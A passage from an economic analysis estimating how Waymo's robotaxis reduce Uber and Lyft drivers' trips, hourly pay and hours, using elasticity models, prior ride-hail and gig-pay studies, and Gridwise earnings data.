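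Waymo might still help Uber's drivers in San Francisco indirectly. Someone who gives up a car because of Waymo may call an Uber when no Waymo is nearby. The formula can account for this if d is a net figure. If Waymo takes 90,000 trips from drivers in the invented city but brings them 20,000 new ones, the net loss is 70,000 and d falls from 0.6 to about 0.47.

Waymo wants to be an alternative to using a personal car, according to Anthony Perez, a policy manager at the company quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Means Way Mo’ Cars, According To Uber Docs* (2026). If it succeeded, d would be lower. But the article points out that Uber and Lyft once made the same promise in New York and did not reduce car ownership there. Some Waymo rides may also be trips that people would not otherwise have taken. In a pilot near Phoenix in 2019 and 2020, which the Federal Transit Administration helped to fund,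 59% of participants said they took more trips in a subsidised ride programme once it included Waymo. However, there were only 51 participants, all older or disabled people who had volunteered, and they paid a flat $3 however far they went. Passengers who pay Waymo's usual fares have much less reason to make extra trips.

Anyone with Uber's and Lyft's local records could run a better test using Waymo's 2026 freeway pause. If the pause caused all of Waymo's summer drop in California, about 42,000 rides a week, and d is 0.6, drivers there should have gained about 25,000 trips a week. That is only 0.4% of the 6 million weekly trips assumed for the state, too little to notice in a statewide total, but the gain might be noticeable on routes where most Waymos had used a freeway. The test would still measure only how riders respond to a short interruption. People who expect Waymo to return in a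 few weeks may call an Uber in the meantime, but some would buy a car if Waymo had gone for good.

### Prices and waiting times

Prices are indirect evidence about d because they affect which passengers choose Waymo. Obi, an app that compares ride-hail prices, collected nearly 90,000 offers in San Francisco between 25 March and 25 April 2025. According to CleanTechnica, it compared requests for the same routes at the same times, so trip length should not explain the price differences. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* gives the averages from Obi's next report, published in January 2026.

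| | Spring 2025 | January 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, average price | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber, average price | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft, average price | $14.44 | $15.47 |
| Waymo's premium over Uber | 31% | 13% |
| Waymo's premium over Lyft | 41% | 27% |

The premium had nearly disappeared on longer trips by the second report, according to Sherwood News. These averages may not match what an individual rider sees. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* describes a test in March and April 2026 with 174 volunteers, in which Uber and Lyft quoted different people significantly different prices for the same ride.

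When Waymo costs 30% to 40% more than a ride with a driver, the people who choose it must value something besides getting there, perhaps privacy or the novelty of a driverless car. Some of them would not have paid for an ordinary Uber. As the premium shrinks, Waymo should attract more people who just want a ride and would otherwise have taken one with a driver, which would raise d.

The gap between Waymo's and Uber's average prices shrank from $4.85 to $2.22, mostly because Uber's rose by $1.89, while Waymo's fell by only 74 cents. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a bus had little new reason to switch, so most of the riders Waymo gained from the narrower gap probably came from Uber. Higher Uber fares could also lower d, because some Waymo passengers would now take the bus if Waymo disappeared. That effect is probably smaller, since people who pay $19.69 for a Waymo can presumably afford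 $17.47 for an Uber.

Longer waits limit how many riders switch to Waymo. In the January report, the average wait was 5.7 minutes for a Waymo, 5.1 for a Lyft and 3.2 for an Uber. Sherwood News reports that Waymo's waits outside the busiest hours had fallen and were often comparable to Uber's and Lyft's. Passengers in a hurry still had good reason to call a driver during the busiest hours, but less reason at quieter times. Shorter waits should raise d much as a smaller premium would, by making Waymo a closer substitute for Uber and Lyft. But they could also attract people who would otherwise have driven or taken a bus, so their effect on d is less certain.

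Lower running costs might eventually allow Waymo to cut its fares sharply. That could reduce d, because cheaper rides would attract people from buses and private cars as well as from Uber and Lyft. Drivers could still lose more trips in total. If Waymo's weekly rides in the invented city doubled to 300,000 and d fell from 0.6 to 0.4, drivers would lose 120,000 trips a week instead of 90,000.

Los Angeles may already be closer to this situation than San Francisco. Uber estimated in February 2026 that robotaxi rides cost about 20% less than an equivalent UberX trip in Los Angeles, but at least 15% more in San Francisco. In a city where nearly everyone travels by car, lower prices could attract many passengers who would otherwise have driven themselves. They could also attract Uber's most price-conscious customers, so it is unclear whether d is higher or lower there.

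## Converting lost trips into drivers' hours and pay

In the invented city, drivers lose 9.6% of their trips if the displacement ratio is 0.6. Hourly pay is pay per trip multiplied by trips per hour, so it may fall by less if drivers also work fewer hours. Suppose pay stays at $12 a trip and drivers used to average two trips an hour, earning $24. If every driver keeps working the same hours, hourly pay falls by 9.6%, to about $21.70. If enough drivers leave that the rest are as busy as before, hourly pay returns to $24 and total hours fall by 9.6%. In both cases, drivers' total pay falls by 9.6%.

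### Splitting the loss between pay and hours

The outcome probably lies between these extremes and depends on how strongly drivers respond to pay. Economists measure this response with the labour-supply elasticity, e, which is roughly the percentage change in hours worked when hourly pay changes by 1%. If e is 1.2, drivers work about 12% more hours when hourly pay rises by 10%.

Let T, L and w be total trips, total hours and average hourly pay, each divided by what it would have been without Waymo. With pay per trip fixed, hourly pay depends only on how many trips there are for each hour of work, so w = T ÷ L. Drivers' response to pay gives a second equation, L = w^e. Putting the second into the first gives w^(1+e) = T, and therefore

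w = T^(1/(1+e)) and L = T^(e/(1+e)).

For a 9.6% loss, T is 0.904. If e is 1.2, w is 0.955 and L is 0.946, so hourly pay falls by about 4.5%, from $24 to $22.92, and total hours fall by about 5.4%. The table shows how the loss divides between hourly pay and hours for other values of e.

| Elasticity e | Fall in hourly pay | Fall in total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody changes their hours) | 9.6% | 0% |
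| 1.2 | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| 1.8 | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Unlimited (drivers leave until pay recovers) | 0% | 9.6% |

The formula leaves out any change in pay per trip. If Uber and Lyft also paid 3% less per trip because so many drivers were idle, then at an elasticity of 1.2, hourly pay would fall by 5.8% and drivers' hours by 6.9%.

### The Boston experiment

The value of 1.2 comes from an experiment with Uber drivers in Boston in 2016. Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2017), in *Uber vs. Taxi*, randomly selected 1,600 drivers who had recently averaged between 5 and 25 hours a week. At the time Uber kept 20% or 25% of each fare. They offered half the drivers a week without this fee and the other half the same deal the following week, so each half could serve as a comparison for the other. Removing the fee raised a driver's pay per fare by 25% or 33% without changing what riders paid.

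About 64% of the drivers accepted, and the offer increased their hours by around 35%. Drivers who accept a deal like this may have been planning to work more anyway, so Angrist and his co-authors based their estimate on who had received an offer, which was random. They got an elasticity of about 1.2. They then let drivers pay a fixed amount, between $15 and $165, for another week with a reduced fee or no fee. Estimates from this second stage ranged from about 1.4 to 1.8. *Uber versus Taxi* (Angrist, Caldwell and Hall, 2021), the published version, kept the main figure of 1.2.

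Uber had almost 20,000 active drivers in Boston that summer, and only a few hundred of them were driving without the fee in any one week, so they could work longer without making trips noticeably harder to find. The experiment therefore measured how individual drivers respond to pay. That is the right input for the formula, which already accounts for drivers competing over a limited number of trips.

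Drivers may have shifted some of the extra hours from Lyft. That would make 1.2 too high to use here, because Waymo takes passengers from both companies and a driver gains little by switching apps. But drivers whose cars were too old for Lyft increased their Uber hours about as much as the others, so switching is unlikely to explain most of the response.

A week is too short to show how many people take up driving or give it up. The offers had almost no effect on whether a driver worked at all that week, and the experiment could not include people who had never signed up. Earlier research cited by Angrist and colleagues found that only about half of Uber's drivers were still on the platform a year after starting, so the workforce can shrink quickly if fewer people join, even if nobody quits because of Waymo. Over several months, e should therefore be higher than 1.2.

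There is also a reason why it could be lower. A driver who knows that a raise will last only a week can work long hours then and rest afterwards. A lasting fall in pay leaves no better week to wait for, and some people will work more to cover their bills. The experiment also left out everyone who averaged more than 25 hours a week, and those drivers have the most bills to cover from driving. (Within the sample, drivers with longer hours did not respond very differently from those with shorter ones.)

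### Hourly pay after Uber changed its fares

Fare changes give better evidence about the longer run. In *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) studied 36 American cities between June 2014 and January 2017, when Uber changed its basic fare several times in each. Drivers received a percentage of the fare, so a higher fare meant more pay per trip.

Drivers' hourly earnings rose as soon as Uber raised the fare, but the gain had more or less disappeared after eight weeks. Drivers worked more hours while riders took fewer trips, so each driver spent more time waiting. Over the long run, a 10% higher fare lowered utilisation by about 7% and raised hourly earnings by only 0.7%, too little to distinguish from zero. Fare cuts had similar effects in reverse, and are relevant here because Waymo also makes driving less rewarding.

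Hall and his co-authors' results imply a rough value for e, though they were not trying to estimate it. After a 10% fare increase, drivers' total time with passengers fell by 2.5%. Since utilisation fell by 7%, their total hours must have risen by about 4.5%. This is roughly six times the rise in hourly pay, so e is about 6. It could be much higher, because the true rise in pay may have been zero. If e is 6, the 9.6% loss of trips in the invented city would lower hourly pay by only 1.4% and hours by 8.3%.

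Waymo has taken years to reach its present size. If drivers still adjust within about two months, enough of them may have left as it grew, or never started, to keep average hourly pay from falling very far. But the adjustment may be slower now, because ride-hail was growing quickly between 2014 and 2017, and a city could lose drivers then by attracting fewer new ones. Hall and Knoepfle worked for Uber and owned shares in it, and Hall also co-wrote the Boston study.

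The running example keeps an elasticity of 1.2 because that estimate comes from a randomised experiment. It implies a 4.5% fall in hourly pay. If the loss of trips lasts, average hourly pay will probably fall by less than 4.5%, and hours by more than 5.4%, unless the platforms also cut pay per trip.

The formula also treats the number of trips as fixed, but having more idle drivers could attract more trips by shortening waits, since the nearest free car is likely to be closer. Hall and colleagues found that the 7% fall in utilisation came with waits about 6% shorter. In the example, utilisation falls by 4.5%, so waits might shorten by about 4%. Uber's average wait in San Francisco was 3.2 minutes in Obi's January report, so a 4% cut would save seven or eight seconds, which would persuade few people to give up a Waymo.

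### Seattle's delivery pay rule

In January 2024 Seattle began requiring delivery apps to pay at least 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile for each task, or $5, whichever is more. Average base pay per task in the city rose from $5.37 to $12.52, according to NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers* (2026). *Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) compares people who had been delivering in Seattle with people delivering elsewhere in Washington State, using records from Gridwise, an app drivers use to track their earnings.

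Among the busier drivers, who had made more than about 20 deliveries a month, total pay per task rose by $3.56 (34%), from $10.37 to $13.93. This was less than the increase in Seattle's base pay, partly because tips fell by $1.51 a task and partly because these drivers also made many deliveries outside the city, where the rule did not apply. They also completed 26% fewer tasks a month. Together, these changes imply almost no change in monthly earnings (1.34 × 0.74 = 0.99), and from the second month on, earnings were about the same as before.

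Their working time did not clearly fall, although the estimates are imprecise. They waited about five minutes longer between tasks and drove about a quarter of a mile further to reach the next one. Utilisation dropped by 11 percentage points. Within three months, people who had started after the rule took effect were doing most of Seattle's deliveries.

An and colleagues attribute this to how easy it is to join. If anyone can sign up, higher pay per task attracts drivers until an hour of delivering is worth no more than an hour of other available work. This is the unlimited-elasticity case in the table above, and it supports the idea that hourly pay returns towards a level set by people's other options.

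With Waymo, the same process would have to run in reverse, with drivers leaving. Seattle is weaker evidence for that, because people can sign up for an app in days but may take longer to find another job. The busier Seattle drivers lost a quarter of their tasks and were no more likely to stop delivering. But their monthly earnings had held up, so they had less reason to quit than a driver who loses trips to Waymo. Few of them switched to driving passengers, and ride-hail drivers might be equally slow to switch to deliveries.

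### Taxi drivers after Uber arrived

Taxi drivers faced similar competition when Uber arrived. *Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2017) used census surveys from 2009 to 2015 to compare the 50 largest American metropolitan areas before and after Uber began operating in each. Hourly earnings of taxi drivers on a company's payroll fell by about 10% relative to areas that Uber had not yet reached. When the comparison allows each area its own trend, the estimate drops to about 8% and is no longer clearly different from zero. Self-employed drivers' hourly earnings seem to have risen by about as much, but that estimate is very uncertain, and the group includes Uber drivers.

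The 10% therefore describes a minority of taxi drivers. In 2010 the taxi and limousine industry had about 42,000 drivers on payrolls and 163,000 self-employed people, according to *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses tax records to follow self-employed drivers who were in the business before Uber, and compares those who earned less than $12,000 from driving in 2010 with those who earned more.

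In cities that did not limit the number of taxis, low earners were 6.6 percentage points more likely to quit in a given year once Uber had been there for four years. Higher earners were no more likely to quit than before, but those who kept driving earned about $1,200 a year less than they otherwise would have, or almost 7% less. Low earners who stayed lost about $600. Losses were smaller or absent in cities that did limit taxis, and drivers in New York earned slightly more.

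The drivers who stayed may also have worked longer hours for this money. Abraham and her co-authors estimated mileage from the expenses that drivers claimed on their taxes, and found that it rose by about 80 miles a week in the cities without limits. They acknowledge that the measure is crude, but if it is even roughly right, pay per hour fell by more than annual earnings did.

These numbers should not be applied directly to Waymo, because Uber competed with taxi drivers by bringing in more drivers. The number of American taxi and ride-hail businesses without employees, most of them individual drivers, grew from just over 200,000 in 2013 to more than 1.3 million in 2019, according to NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* (2024). Taxi drivers' earnings could fall even as the total number of passengers grew, because many more drivers were competing for them. Waymo adds no drivers,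 and each person who quits driving because of it leaves more trips for the rest, so its effect on pay should be milder than Uber's for the same loss of passengers.

In other respects Waymo is a harder competitor. Uber's new drivers would log out when they earned too little, which limited how far earnings could fall, whereas Waymo's cars stay on the road however little human drivers earn. Taxi drivers could also switch to driving for Uber, but Uber drivers cannot use their cars to carry passengers for Waymo. The earnings that Abraham and colleagues measured include those of taxi drivers who switched.

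### Expressing the loss as a number of drivers

If 60% of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides would otherwise have gone to human drivers, drivers nationwide lose 300,000 trips a week. At 1.5 trips an hour, those trips would take 200,000 hours, enough work for 10,000 people driving 20 hours a week. About two thirds of those drivers would be in California, where Waymo provides about two thirds of its rides.

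All three rates are assumptions, and older data suggest that the trips-per-hour rate is low. A typical Uber trip in the fare study took 16 minutes and covered six miles. If the driver needs another four minutes to reach the rider, each trip takes 20 minutes, and a driver who completes 1.5 an hour is busy half the time. IVN's *What to Know About Gig Worker Pay Before Voting on Prop 22*, from 2020, put waiting at 28% to 33% of drivers' time on the apps. With that much waiting, a driver could complete about two trips an hour, which would lower the estimate from 10,000 drivers to 7,500.

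Twenty hours a week may be low too. In July 2016, Boston's Uber drivers collected an average of $541 in fares in each week that they worked. At $20 an hour, which Angrist and his co-authors treat as realistic, that is about 27 hours. Using 27 hours a week and two trips an hour lowers the total to about 5,600 drivers. However, drivers do not work every week, and neither source describes 2026, so 10,000 remains a reasonable round estimate, though the actual number could be somewhat lower. With the other two assumptions unchanged, a displacement ratio of 0.3 gives 5,000 drivers and a ratio of 0.9 gives 15,000.

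Ten thousand drivers is under 1% of the 1.3 million businesses counted in 2019, but almost all of the loss falls on a few cities. Ten thousand is also about half the number of people who drove for Uber in Boston in 2016.

Waymo has put fewer than 10,000 drivers out of work, because that figure converts all of the lost trips into hours, and part of the loss is lower hourly pay for people who are still driving. Hours fall by a little over half of the 200,000 with an elasticity of 1.2, and by close to nine tenths with an elasticity of 6. Some of that reduction comes from people who drive a few hours less each week or never sign up, so the number who quit would be smaller than the drop in hours suggests.

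### Why full-time drivers lose more

A 4.5% fall in average hourly pay affects some drivers more than others. For example, someone who drives 45 hours a week in a car bought for the job takes in $1,080 at two trips an hour and $12 a trip. Fuel and wear cost $3 a trip, or $270, and the car loan and insurance cost another $250 a week, which leaves $560. If trips per hour fall by 4.5%, the driver completes about 86 trips instead of 90 and has $524 left, a loss of just over 6%. If nobody in the city cuts their hours and trips per hour fall by the full 9.6%, the loss is about 14%.

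Someone who drives ten hours a week in a car the family would own anyway has no such fixed cost. Their weekly earnings after fuel and wear fall from $180 to about $172, the same 4.5% drop as in hourly pay, and they can easily stop. Anyone who stops because pay has dropped from $24 to $22.92 an hour loses at most about a dollar for each hour given up, since they must value some other use of that time at nearly $23 or more.

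The full-time driver can get back to $560 by working about 47 hours instead of 45. Many drivers with loan payments due may do this, as the taxi drivers seem to have done. But their extra hours increase competition for the remaining trips. If enough drivers respond this way, the elasticity for the whole city is lower than 1.2 and hourly pay falls further.

The second stage of the Boston experiment suggests how drivers feel about fixed payments. The lease resembled a small car loan because the driver owed it regardless of the week's fares. Angrist and his co-authors set the prices so that about 60% of drivers should have gained from a lease, yet only about 45% bought one. On average, drivers behaved as if a lease cost one and a half times its actual price. Many evidently disliked owing a fixed amount when their earnings were uncertain, even for a week, and a driver with a car loan may have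 years of payments left.

In earlier evidence from Seattle, busier drivers lost a quarter of their tasks. Occasional drivers showed no clear decline, but too few of them continued driving to make the comparison reliable. Among taxi drivers, low earners left, while higher earners stayed and lost more in dollars. The average loss can therefore look mild partly because people who did not depend on the work have left.

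### California's pay guarantee

Proposition 22 guarantees California's drivers a minimum only for "engaged time", which excludes time spent waiting for a request, according to the legal definition on FindLaw. The California Business and Professions Code's *Earnings Guarantee* (2020) does not count tips towards the minimum. The company compares a driver's total pay with the guaranteed total over a period of up to 14 days and makes up any shortfall, so a badly paid trip may not lead to a top-up if other trips paid well.

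California's minimum wage rose to $16.90 an hour in January 2026, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2025). Where no higher local minimum applies, 120% of that is $20.28 for each engaged hour. The California State Treasurer's Office's *Per-Mile Compensation Annual Adjustment for App-based Drivers* lists the 2026 mileage allowance as 37 cents a mile.

For a trip of 20 minutes and seven miles, including the drive to the rider, the guarantee is $6.76 for the time plus $2.59 for the miles, or $9.35 in total. The driver in the example gets $12 a trip, so the company owes nothing extra. The next table shows what happens as trips become less frequent.

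| Trips per logged-in hour | Pay per logged-in hour | Guaranteed minimum per logged-in hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $24.00 | $18.70 |
| 1.91 (4.5% fewer) | $22.92 | $17.86 |
| 1.5 | $18.00 | $14.03 |
| 1 | $12.00 | $9.35 |

When drivers lose trips, the guaranteed minimum falls in proportion to their pay. Even a driver who gets only one trip an hour, earning $12 before car expenses, receives no top-up, although the state's minimum wage for employees is $16.90 an hour. The guarantee would help if Uber or Lyft responded to idle drivers by cutting pay per trip below $9.35.

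Drivers may be able to negotiate better terms. Since January 2026, drivers in California have had the right to bargain as a group with the ride-hail companies, which must discuss earnings, among other subjects. Proposition 22 stays in force. According to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Transportation network company drivers* (2025), a union with the support of 30% of active drivers could apply from May 2026 to represent them. Active drivers are those who completed at least the median number of rides over the previous six months, so the 30% is counted only among the busier half of the workforce, who also have the most to lose from Waymo.

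Higher pay per trip might not help drivers for long. In the model that An and his co-authors use to explain Seattle, a minimum payment per task raises drivers' earnings only if something limits the number of new drivers and customers don't cut back too much when prices rise. A union could instead ask for pay while waiting, which would at least cover the time drivers spend without a trip. But this would also attract more people to log in and wait. The companies would probably want to limit how many could do so, and drivers would lose some of their freedom to choose when they work.

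## Checking the estimate against drivers' earnings records

In the invented city, where Waymo carries 15% of the trips, drivers' trips per hour and hourly pay are about 4.5% lower than they would have been without it. Uber and Lyft have the records to test this prediction, but they don't publish them. The best public substitute is the set of statistics that Gridwise publishes from its users' pooled records. Gridwise is the earnings-tracking app that also supplied the Seattle delivery data.

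Gridwise has released figures on cities with robotaxis three times since August 2025. In the first two releases, drivers in those cities were mostly doing worse. In the third, drivers in San Francisco were earning 16% more per quarter than two years earlier. All three can be right, but none isolates Waymo's effect.

### What Gridwise's sample can miss

Gridwise (2026) reports having records of more than 800 million trips, so chance errors should be small in large cities. Selection bias is a greater concern because drivers choose to install the app, and those who track their earnings may be more committed to the work than those who don't. Even so, most of them are probably not full-time. Axios' *What robotaxis will mean for Uber and Lyft drivers* (2025) put average earnings in Gridwise's data at about $23 an hour, and at $513 a week for Uber drivers, which implies about 22 hours a week on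 Uber.

Drivers who quit drop out of the data, which can make earnings appear to rise. Suppose five drivers earn $1,000, $2,000, $6,000, $9,000 and $12,000 a quarter, for a median of $6,000. If the two lowest earners quit, the median rises to $9,000, although nobody earns more. Gridwise mostly compares medians for a whole market from one period to the next, so its figures could be skewed in this way.

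Its markets, which the business news site Quartz describes as metropolitan areas, are also larger than Waymo's service areas. A driver who works in a distant suburb and never sees a Waymo still counts towards the city's median.

Drivers nationally averaged $24.41 per working hour and $15.78 per trip in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft*. Dividing hourly earnings by earnings per trip gives 1.55 trips an hour, close to the 1.5 used earlier to convert lost trips into hours of work. At that rate and 22 hours a week, 300,000 lost trips would be enough work for about 8,800 drivers, somewhat fewer than the earlier estimate of 10,000.

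### Hourly pay in the year to July 2025

In April 2025, Gridwise saw little sign of an effect. Its chief executive, Ryan Green, told Axios that drivers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix were taking as many trips as before. Four months later, Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* (2025) compared July 2025 with July 2024 and found that hourly pay had fallen in all four of the robotaxi cities it examined. The utilisation figures below for San Francisco and the whole country come from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, which summarises the same release.

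| Change, July 2024 to July 2025 | San Francisco | Los Angeles | Phoenix | Austin | Nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour | −6.9% | −4.7% | −3.8% | −5.3% | +1.0% |
| Pay per trip | −3.1% | +0.4% | −2.4% | −5.3% | +3.4% |
| Trips per hour | −5.1% | −9.9% | +0.9% | +1.3% | −2.7% |
| Utilisation | −3.1% | −8.6% | +1.4% | +1.3% | −2.9% |
| Pay per month | +7.8% | −18.4% | −9.0% | −7.0% | +8.0% |

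Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't have to be consistent with each other. In Los Angeles, trips per hour fell by 9.9% and pay per trip barely changed. Hourly pay should therefore have fallen by nearly 10%, but median hourly pay fell by only 4.7%. Any one of these figures could be several percentage points away from what happened to a typical driver.

Drivers in San Francisco and Los Angeles completed fewer trips per hour, as the model predicts when robotaxis take passengers. Drivers in Phoenix and Austin completed slightly more, and each trip paid less. Waymo had only about 100 cars in Austin at the time, according to The Rideshare Guy. Uber and Lyft may have cut pay there for reasons related to robotaxis, but not because drivers were idle, since their utilisation had gone up.

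Drivers' working hours appear to have changed considerably, judging by their monthly earnings. A San Francisco driver who earned 6.9% less per hour but 7.8% more per month must have worked about 16% more hours, and Gridwise also suggests that longer hours explain the higher monthly earnings. The same calculation gives about 14% fewer hours in Los Angeles and about 7% more nationwide. These estimates are rough because each comes from dividing one median by another.

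Only Los Angeles and Austin allow something close to a before-and-after comparison. Waymo opened fully in Los Angeles in November 2024 and in Austin in March 2025. It had offered commercial service in Phoenix since 2020 and expanded in San Francisco in June 2024, so the year's change in those two cities could at most show the effect of Waymo's growth.

July 2025 was also an unusual month in Los Angeles, because protests had reduced Waymo's ridership there. Yet trips per hour fell most in Los Angeles, so it is hard to attribute the whole fall to Waymo.

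### Trips per hour at the end of 2025

The January 2026 release added Atlanta and compared the last quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2024. Gridwise reported that trips per hour fell by 5.32% in the five robotaxi cities and by 2.56% nationwide. In Los Angeles, they fell by nearly 10%. Hourly gross pay rose by about 2% nationwide but fell in three of the five cities. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* puts those pay declines at 3.7% in Los Angeles, 1.7% in San Francisco and 0.4% in Phoenix.

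These declines in hourly pay were smaller than those in the August release, even though Waymo was carrying more passengers. San Francisco's decline shrank from 6.9% to 1.7%. Drivers may have begun to adjust, as the fare-change research would predict, or the platforms may have begun to pay more. The July figures may also have overstated the decline, because comparisons of single months are noisier than comparisons of whole quarters.

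According to Quartz, hourly base pay fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco. But Austin was not among the cities where hourly gross pay fell, so bonuses or other extras probably made up the difference there.

More waiting explains only part of the fall in trips per hour. Quartz also reports that utilisation fell by 2.5% in the five cities and by 2.1% nationwide, a difference of only 0.4 percentage points. Trips per hour depend on both utilisation and trip length, so the average trip must have become about 3% longer in the robotaxi cities, compared with about 0.5% nationwide. Longer trips therefore account for roughly half of the fall in trips per hour in those cities.

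Waymo could have caused this as well. Its rides in California average under four miles, so it may be taking the short trips and leaving drivers with the longer ones. That is an inference, but it fits with Gridwise's finding that gross pay per trip rose in most of the five cities. A driver who does fewer, longer trips loses less income than the fall in trips per hour suggests.

### Platform fees from 2024 to 2026

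Gridwise's third release, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* (autumn 2026), covers a longer period, from the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. It focuses on the platform fee rate, the percentage of the rider's payment that Uber or Lyft keeps. It reports that the median rate fell by 17.6% in the five cities and rose by 6.9% in the rest of the country. These are relative changes, so a 17.6% fall would take a rate of 20% to about 16.5%.

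| City | Change in platform fee rate, Q2 2024 to Q2 2026 |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | −46.3% (from 19.0% to 10.2%) |
| Atlanta | −28.7% (from 18.4% to 13.1%) |
| Austin | −18.4% |
| Phoenix | −12.9% |
| Los Angeles | −3.3% |

The median fee per trip fell from $2.61 to $2.25 in the robotaxi cities and rose to $3.54 elsewhere. The gap grew from $0.36 to $1.29.

The platforms also shifted extra pay from incentives to bonuses. In the five cities, average incentive pay fell from 41 cents a trip to 18 cents, while bonus pay rose from 50 cents to $1.43, so the two together rose by 70 cents. The August 2025 release reported deep cuts in incentives, which Gridwise described as rewards such as streaks and quests, but those cuts don't reflect the growth in bonuses.

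San Francisco changed the most. The median rider paid $16.95 in both periods, while the median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64. If the whole $1.46 difference went to drivers, and they were already receiving the other $13.85, their pay per trip rose by about 10.5%. If taxes or insurance took part of the $13.85, the percentage increase was larger because drivers started from a lower base. Higher pay per trip would therefore account for at least two thirds of the 16% rise in quarterly earnings, and extra trips for the rest.

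Los Angeles drivers saw little of this, because their platforms' fee rate hardly changed. Citing Gridwise's analysis, Tidmarsh (2026) reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that drivers there had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived.

### How drivers could lose trips and still earn more

Part of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different periods. Suppose a driver made $24 an hour in mid-2024, $22.50 in mid-2025 and $25 in mid-2026. A one-year comparison made in 2025 would show a 6% fall, while a two-year comparison made in 2026 would show a 4% rise. Something like this may have happened in San Francisco. National hourly pay rose by only about 1% in the year to July 2025 but by 7.3% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and San Francisco's drivers probably got some of that later increase.

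Quarterly earnings also reflect any change in hours worked. In the first release, San Francisco drivers' monthly earnings were already up 7.8%, while their hourly pay was down 6.9%. Two years of growth at 7.8% would produce the 16% rise in the third release, so the latest figure doesn't necessarily mean that anything improved after 2025. Drivers who worked longer hours to earn more may not feel better off. The rise also isn't clearly better than the national trend, since drivers nationwide earned 8.0% more per month in the year to July 2025.

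Fewer drivers could raise median earnings in two ways. Those who stay get a larger share of the trips, as in the labour-supply model. And if mostly occasional drivers leave, the median rises even if nobody's pay changes, as in the example of the five drivers. Both explanations are inferences, since a rise in median earnings doesn't show whether anyone left.

The claim that Uber and Lyft gave up fees to keep drivers is also an inference. Gridwise says only that the platforms appear to be changing how they pay drivers in these cities. But the explanation makes economic sense. Some drivers who lose trips to Waymo will leave unless each remaining trip pays more. If the platforms lose too many drivers, riders wait longer and more of them choose Waymo. The platforms can't easily pass the cost of higher pay on to riders, because Waymo is competing for them, so the remaining option is to keep less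 of each fare.

The amounts are plausible too. In the running example, a platform could raise hourly pay from $22.92 back to $24 by paying about $12.57 per trip instead of $12. San Francisco's median fee fell by $1.46, enough to fund more than twice that 57-cent increase.

Rider prices are also consistent with Waymo holding them down. San Francisco's median price was the same in 2026 as in 2024, while Uber's national median rose by 10.3% in the last year of that period alone. This evidence doesn't explain why the fee rate fell so much less in Los Angeles. Waymo's rides are more thinly spread there, so the platforms may have felt less pressure to respond.

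The running example did not allow for a rise in pay per trip, but evidence from San Francisco suggests that it can rise. If it does, the platforms bear part of the loss, and the model overstates the fall in drivers' hourly pay.

### Comparing the records with the model

The January release provides the most direct test, because it reports trips per hour. Subtracting the national change from the local one gives −5.32 − (−2.56) = −2.76 percentage points. If Waymo were the only reason the five cities differed from the rest of the country, it would have reduced drivers' trips per hour there by nearly 3%.

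Gridwise measured the change over one year, so its figure can't be compared directly with the 4.5% in the running example, which is the total loss since before Waymo arrived. Waymo's weekly rides probably about tripled over that year. If its share of trips rose from 5% to 15%, then with a displacement ratio of 0.6, drivers would have lost 3.1% of their trips by the start of the year and 9.6% by the end. The table below shows the resulting change in trips per hour over the year. It also covers a rise in share from 3% to 8%, which may be more realistic for whole metropolitan areas.

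| Elasticity e | Fall in trips per hour if share rose from 5% to 15% | Fall if share rose from 3% to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| 1.2 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The 2.76-point difference is close to the 3.1% the model predicts with an elasticity of 1.2 and the larger rise in share, but nearly double the prediction with the smaller rise. The records are therefore compatible with the model, but also with quite different values of e and d. If utilisation is the better measure of lost work, the difference is only 0.4 points, which is closer to what the model predicts when drivers respond strongly to pay.

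The subtraction may slightly understate the difference between the two groups, because the nationwide benchmark in the January release presumably includes the five cities. If those cities made up a fifth of the country's trips, trips per hour elsewhere would have fallen by only about 1.9%, and the difference would be nearly 3.5 points.

The model clearly underpredicts the decline in Los Angeles, where trips per hour fell by about seven points more than they did nationwide. Even in spring 2026, Waymo had at most about 10% of the county's ride-hail trips. With a displacement ratio of 0.6, that would have lowered drivers' trips per hour by about 6% if none of them responded by working less. That is the total effect since Waymo arrived, while the decline in the earnings records happened in one year. Something besides Waymo must have lowered trips per hour in Los Angeles, unless nearly all of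 Waymo's riders came from Uber and Lyft and nearly all of its growth happened in that year. The survey in which only 5% of the county's residents had used a robotaxi in the past year also makes Waymo unlikely to explain the whole decline.

### Why the difference is not Waymo's effect

Subtracting the national change removes anything that affected every city equally. It doesn't remove the effects of other differences between the five cities and the rest of the country, and Waymo did not choose those cities at random. Gridwise acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other influences on a market.

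Figures from Solo, another app that gig workers use to track their earnings, show how much changes in drivers' earnings can differ between cities without Waymo. The Rideshare Guy reports that average hourly earnings in Solo's data fell by 2% nationwide in 2025, from $17.41 to $17.06, but by nearly 8% in Denver, 4.4% in Las Vegas and nearly 4% in Houston. Waymo was not open to the public in any of those three cities that year. It launched in Denver on 1 September 2026, according to Herger. In Atlanta, where Waymo carried passengers for part of 2025, earnings rose by about 1%.

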